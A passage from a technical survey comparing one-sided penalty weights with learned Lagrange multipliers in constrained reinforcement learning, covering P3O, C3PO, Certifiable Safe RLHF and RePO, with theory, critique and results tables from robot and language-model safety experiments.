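The first inequality holds because κ is at least λ*, and the second because max(0, x) is never less than x. The third holds because π* maximizes the Lagrangian at λ*. The last line follows from complementary slackness. Since π* is within the budget, its penalty is zero and its penalized score is J_R(π*), so no policy has a higher penalized score.

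Zhang and colleagues go slightly further and state that the two problems have exactly the same solutions when κ is at least λ*. This fails when κ equals λ*, because in the two-answer problem with κ = 1, every p from 0.2 to 1 has the same score. If κ is greater than λ*, the first inequality is strict for any policy over budget, so no such policy can tie for the best score. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, prove this strict version for problems where the reward is concave and the cost is convex.

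Without those assumptions, a κ above the local multiplier may still be too small. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives an example that amounts to choosing an angle x between 0 and 90 degrees, with reward 1 − cos x and cost sin x. With a budget of 0.5, the best allowed angle is 30 degrees, where the reward is 0.13 and the multiplier is 0.58. With κ = 1, 30 degrees is a local optimum with a score of 0.13, but 90 degrees scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. 30 degrees becomes the best choice only when κ exceeds 1.73, three times the multiplier. The proof for P3O assumes that a point meeting the usual first-order conditions also maximizes the Lagrangian. This assumption can fail for neural networks in the same way.

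### Threshold priority from a finite number

Where the theorem applies, λ* is the most reward a policy can gain per unit over budget. If the penalty per unit, κ, is greater than λ*, going over budget never produces a net gain. The policy therefore follows threshold priority, even though κ is finite and still sets a rate of exchange between reward and each unit over budget.

The guarantee holds only while the rewards stay the same. A κ of 10 is enough for the delivery robot at first, but not once the short route is worth 200 parcels and λ* is about 26.7. Some problems have no suitable κ, such as the earlier one in which a robot's collisions rise with the square of its speed and the collision budget is zero.

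The designer must therefore still guess how large λ* could be. The bound based on slack can help. For the delivery robot, the long route alone is enough to show that any κ above 15 works. With several constraints, κ must exceed the largest of their multipliers.

*Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to use one-sided penalties with a low weight. The method infers an unknown cost function from an expert's behaviour, and it uses one-sided penalties because a Lagrangian version of the problem oscillated. It first lowers the cost alone until the cost is within the limit, then optimizes the penalized objective, and repeats both steps. With a large weight, the second step usually keeps the solution within the limit, so the algorithm can skip the first.

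### P3O in robot tasks

P3O adds the one-sided penalty to the PPO objective and limits how far each update can move the policy, in both the reward and cost terms. Zhang and colleagues used κ = 20 on every task. They rescaled the estimated advantages to a standard spread so that one value would work across tasks. An advantage measures how much better or worse an action is than the policy's average. In another version, κ grows by a constant factor at each step until it reaches a maximum.

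They also give a reason to avoid a very large κ. The algorithm evaluates a new policy on states that the old policy visited, and the worst-case error from this shortcut grows in proportion to κ.

The main comparison covered two tasks with five random seeds each. In AntCircle, a four-legged robot earns reward for running around a wide circle but must stay inside a narrower safe region. In PointGather, a robot collects apples and must avoid bombs. FOCOPS is another algorithm with a learned multiplier.

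| Method | AntCircle: reward / cost (limit 50) | PointGather: reward / cost (limit 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| P3O | 253.9 / 46.2 | 4.57 / 0.51 |
| CPO | 214.5 / 57.7 | 3.11 / 0.73 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 189.8 / 27.7 | 3.49 / 0.48 |
| FOCOPS | 232.1 / 34.5 | 3.14 / 0.51 |

P3O earned about a third more reward than PPO-Lagrangian on both AntCircle and PointGather. On AntCircle, PPO-Lagrangian left nearly half its safety budget unused. Once a multiplier has converged, the policy leaves budget unused only if the multiplier is zero, so the multiplier in those runs had probably not converged, and PPO-Lagrangian might have earned more reward with better tuning. PointGather is stronger evidence for P3O because the two methods had almost the same safety cost there.

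In a navigation task with separate limits on hazards and pillars, P3O met both limits. Versions that penalized only one exceeded the limit on the other. Zhang and colleagues also report stable results over a wide range of κ, which fits the theorem.

Milosevic and colleagues improved P3O with an algorithm called C3PO, which starts penalizing the policy before it reaches its cost limit. Each update can raise the cost without penalty by only a fraction of the gap between the current cost and the limit. The experiments set this fraction to 5 percent, so with a limit of 25 and a current cost of 5, the next update can raise the cost by 1 without penalty. The policy therefore approaches the limit gradually. If it is already over the limit, the penalty is the same as P3O's.

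The tests covered eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a budget of 25, five seeds per task and 10 million training steps. C3PO's penalty weight was 30. The table shows five of the tasks.

| Task | C3PO: reward / cost | PPO-Lagrangian: reward / cost | PID: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,458 / 13.3 | 3,033 / 23.2 | 3,036 / 26.5 |
| Humanoid | 5,389 / 1.2 | 5,814 / 12.7 | 5,877 / 20.3 |
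| Hopper | 1,674 / 9.9 | 240 / 38.8 | 1,657 / 18.6 |
| PointGoal | 23.8 / 37.9 | 9.4 / 22.5 | 6.1 / 21.8 |
| CarButton | 2.3 / 53.4 | 0.3 / 39.2 | −1.2 / 23.8 |

C3PO met the budget on six of the eight tasks, compared with five for the PID controller and four for PPO-Lagrangian. Milosevic and colleagues report that it also earned more reward and controlled cost more tightly than earlier one-sided penalties, including P3O. But it was very cautious on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, as the chatter calculation predicts for a high weight, and its cost on CarButton was more than twice the budget. The theorem describes the best policy, which training may not find.

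### Certifiable Safe-RLHF

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) applies a one-sided penalty to language models. It keeps most of Safe RLHF's training procedure but replaces the learned multiplier with a fixed weight and the cost model with its own.

Pandit and colleagues object that a learned multiplier needs continual tuning, makes training unstable and guarantees safety only on average over training, although averaging the parameters of a large model isn't feasible. The objection about averaging applies to the standard guarantees, but Li, Ju and Shroff have since proved that the final policy converges under an optimistic update. Pandit and colleagues also write that the multiplier needs tuning for individual prompts, but Safe RLHF uses a single multiplier for all prompts and adjusts it automatically.

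The theorem shows that if rewards are at most R_max in size and κ ≥ R_max/ε, the best penalized policy exceeds the budget by at most ε and gets at least as much reward as the best policy within the budget. The proof uses the fact that the policy within the budget incurs no penalty, while a policy that exceeded the budget by more than ε would incur a penalty of more than R_max, which is more than it could gain in reward.

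This argument doesn't require a saddle point or concavity, so it applies to neural networks if training finds the best policy and some policy meets the budget. However, its bound on κ is too low if rewards can be negative. The rewards of two policies can then differ by 2R_max, so the bound should be κ ≥ 2R_max/ε. The bound is also loose. In the two-answer problem, it requires κ ≥ 100 to limit the excess to 0.01, but the best policy has no excess for any κ above 1.

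The team used κ = 20. The new cost model outputs a probability of harm between 0 and 1, and the training settings clip scores at 50. With R_max = 50 and κ = 20, the paper's formula limits the excess to 2.5, which is more than the cost's entire range. Limiting it to 0.05 would require κ = 1,000, or 2,000 with the corrected formula. The theorem therefore guarantees very little about the trained model unless its actual rewards are far smaller than 50.

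The published settings list thresholds of −0.4 and −0.5. A probability can't be negative, so if these numbers are literal, the penalty never switches off and κ is an ordinary fixed weight of 20. The minus signs may just be a convention in the code. But when the team raised κ to 30, every answer scored as safe and many became much less helpful. Increasing a one-sided penalty that is already large enough shouldn't change the best policy, so either training was far from that policy or the penalty still applied to answers within the limit.

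People compared answers from the new model and Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts. They preferred the new model for helpfulness 602 times and Safe RLHF 503 times, with 67 ties. For harmlessness, the count was 677 to 455, with 40 ties.

### Separating the penalty from the cost model

Those preferences could reflect the new cost model as much as the penalty. Pandit and colleagues trained it on 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe, including many harmless answers with alarming words such as "hacking". In their test on 1,000 labelled answers, Safe RLHF's cost model wrongly flagged 422 of 466 safe answers as unsafe and was 58 percent accurate overall. Dai and colleagues reported 85.9 percent accuracy for their third-round cost model, so the two teams may have used different versions or scales.

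In an ablation that separates the two changes, the team trained a model with each combination of cost model and objective, then collected each model's answer to each of the 200 prompts in JailbreakBench, a public set of requests for harmful content. Human evaluators and WildGuard, an external safety classifier, judged the answers.

| Cost model | Objective | Safe (human) | Safe and helpful (human) | Safe (WildGuard) |
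|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Learned multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| Safe RLHF | One-sided penalty | 67.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| New | Learned multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| New | One-sided penalty | 91.5% | 85.5% | 93.5% |

The penalty raised the share of safe answers by 10.5 percentage points with the old cost model and by 20.5 with the new one. On the team's own prompts, the gains were 6.3 and 18.3 points. These results are good evidence that changing the objective helped.

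This result is weaker evidence that the one-sided shape was responsible. The penalty had a weight of 20 from the first update, whereas Safe RLHF's multiplier starts near 1 and grows with the size of the violation. Violations under the new cost model are at most about 1, so the multiplier would rise slowly unless the team also raised the multiplier's learning rate. Training a model with an ordinary fixed weight of 20 would show how much of the gain came from the penalty's corner at the budget and how much from its heavier weight.

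The penalty also still applies to an average, so safe answers can offset harmful ones. If the limit is 0.4, there is no penalty even when 40 percent of answers are certain to be harmful, as long as the rest are perfectly safe. Small batches reduce this offsetting. In a batch of four, one clearly harmful answer gives an average of 0.25, which is not penalized, but two give 0.5, which is.

Pandit and colleagues do apply the penalty to individual answers after training, when the model writes ten answers and a scoring rule picks one. On 80 prompts, human reviewers judged 76 of the selected answers safe, compared with 49 for Safe RLHF.

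### Penalizing each answer during training

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, by Peng, Guo and colleagues, brings the separate penalty into training. Its algorithm, RePO, maximizes

average of (R − λ max(0, C)) − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where R and C are the reward and cost of a single answer. A very safe answer now earns no credit that could offset a harmful one. For the earlier set of answers split evenly between costs of −6 and 6, RePO counts an average violation of 3, where Safe RLHF counts none. In each batch, the algorithm trains safe answers for reward alone and unsafe ones for a mixture of reward and lower cost.

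λ is not fixed in RePO. Each update adds a multiple of the average violation, which can't be negative, so λ only ever rises, up to a cap. The cap is necessary because no policy can have a violation below zero. The constraint therefore has no slack, and λ* may be infinite. For Alpaca-7B the cap was 15, and the algorithm also scaled the reward term down to a tenth, so an unsafe answer's cost could carry 150 times the weight of its reward. This comes close to strict priority for unsafe answers, while safe answers face no pressure to become safer.

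Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF on two starting models. Beaver-v1's reward and cost models guided training and also produced the scores in the middle three columns. GPT-4o judged safety separately, mostly on other prompts.

| Model and method | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe by cost model | Safe by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, untrained | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
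| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

Safe RLHF's average cost on Llama was far below the limit of 0, yet 23 percent of its answers were unsafe according to the same cost model. In another experiment, the starting model already met the average limit on its training prompts. At the end of training, Safe RLHF still produced unsafe answers to about a third of the prompts in each batch, while RePO did so for only a few out of 128.

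Other settings differed besides the one-sided penalty, although the paper treats the comparison as a test of the penalty alone. On Llama, RePO's policy learning rate was 2.5 times Safe RLHF's, and the listed settings scale down the reward only for RePO. For Alpaca, the comparison model was the published Beaver-v1. The batch experiment is more convincing because it shows the specific failure that the penalty should fix.

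### The case for keeping a learned multiplier

Defenders of learned multipliers can reply that these need no advance bound on λ*. If the penalty is too weak, the cost stays over budget and λ keeps rising, whereas a fixed κ does not adjust. Ramirez and colleagues make a related case against fixed weights. In one of their examples, a designer who wanted a neural network to use only half its parameters needed seven complete training runs to find a suitable weight, while a constrained method needed one. In another, a learned multiplier hit its target with step sizes that differed by orders of magnitude, but none of the same values worked as a fixed weight.

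Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt penalties that apply only to violations. A one-sided penalty keeps the budget in the objective, so anyone can check the result against it, and one sufficiently large κ can work for many budgets. The designer mainly has to avoid setting κ too low, which is easier than finding an exact weight.

Learned multipliers can also have bounds set in advance. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) restricts λ to between 0 and a set maximum, as Ding and colleagues did, and the public Safe RLHF script caps it at 5. A cap below λ* fails in the same way as a κ that is too low.

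A high cap does little harm, however, because λ approaches it only if violations persist, whereas a high κ applies in full every time the policy exceeds its budget. Belouadah and colleagues warn that large penalty weights can make gradients noisier and policies too conservative. A learned multiplier is therefore safer when the designer has little idea of λ*, provided something damps its oscillations.

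RePO and the second version of P3O raise the one-sided penalty weight during training, which avoids much of the guesswork in choosing it. Once the weight exceeds λ*, raising it further doesn't change the best policy, so unlike an ordinary multiplier, it never has to come back down after overshooting.
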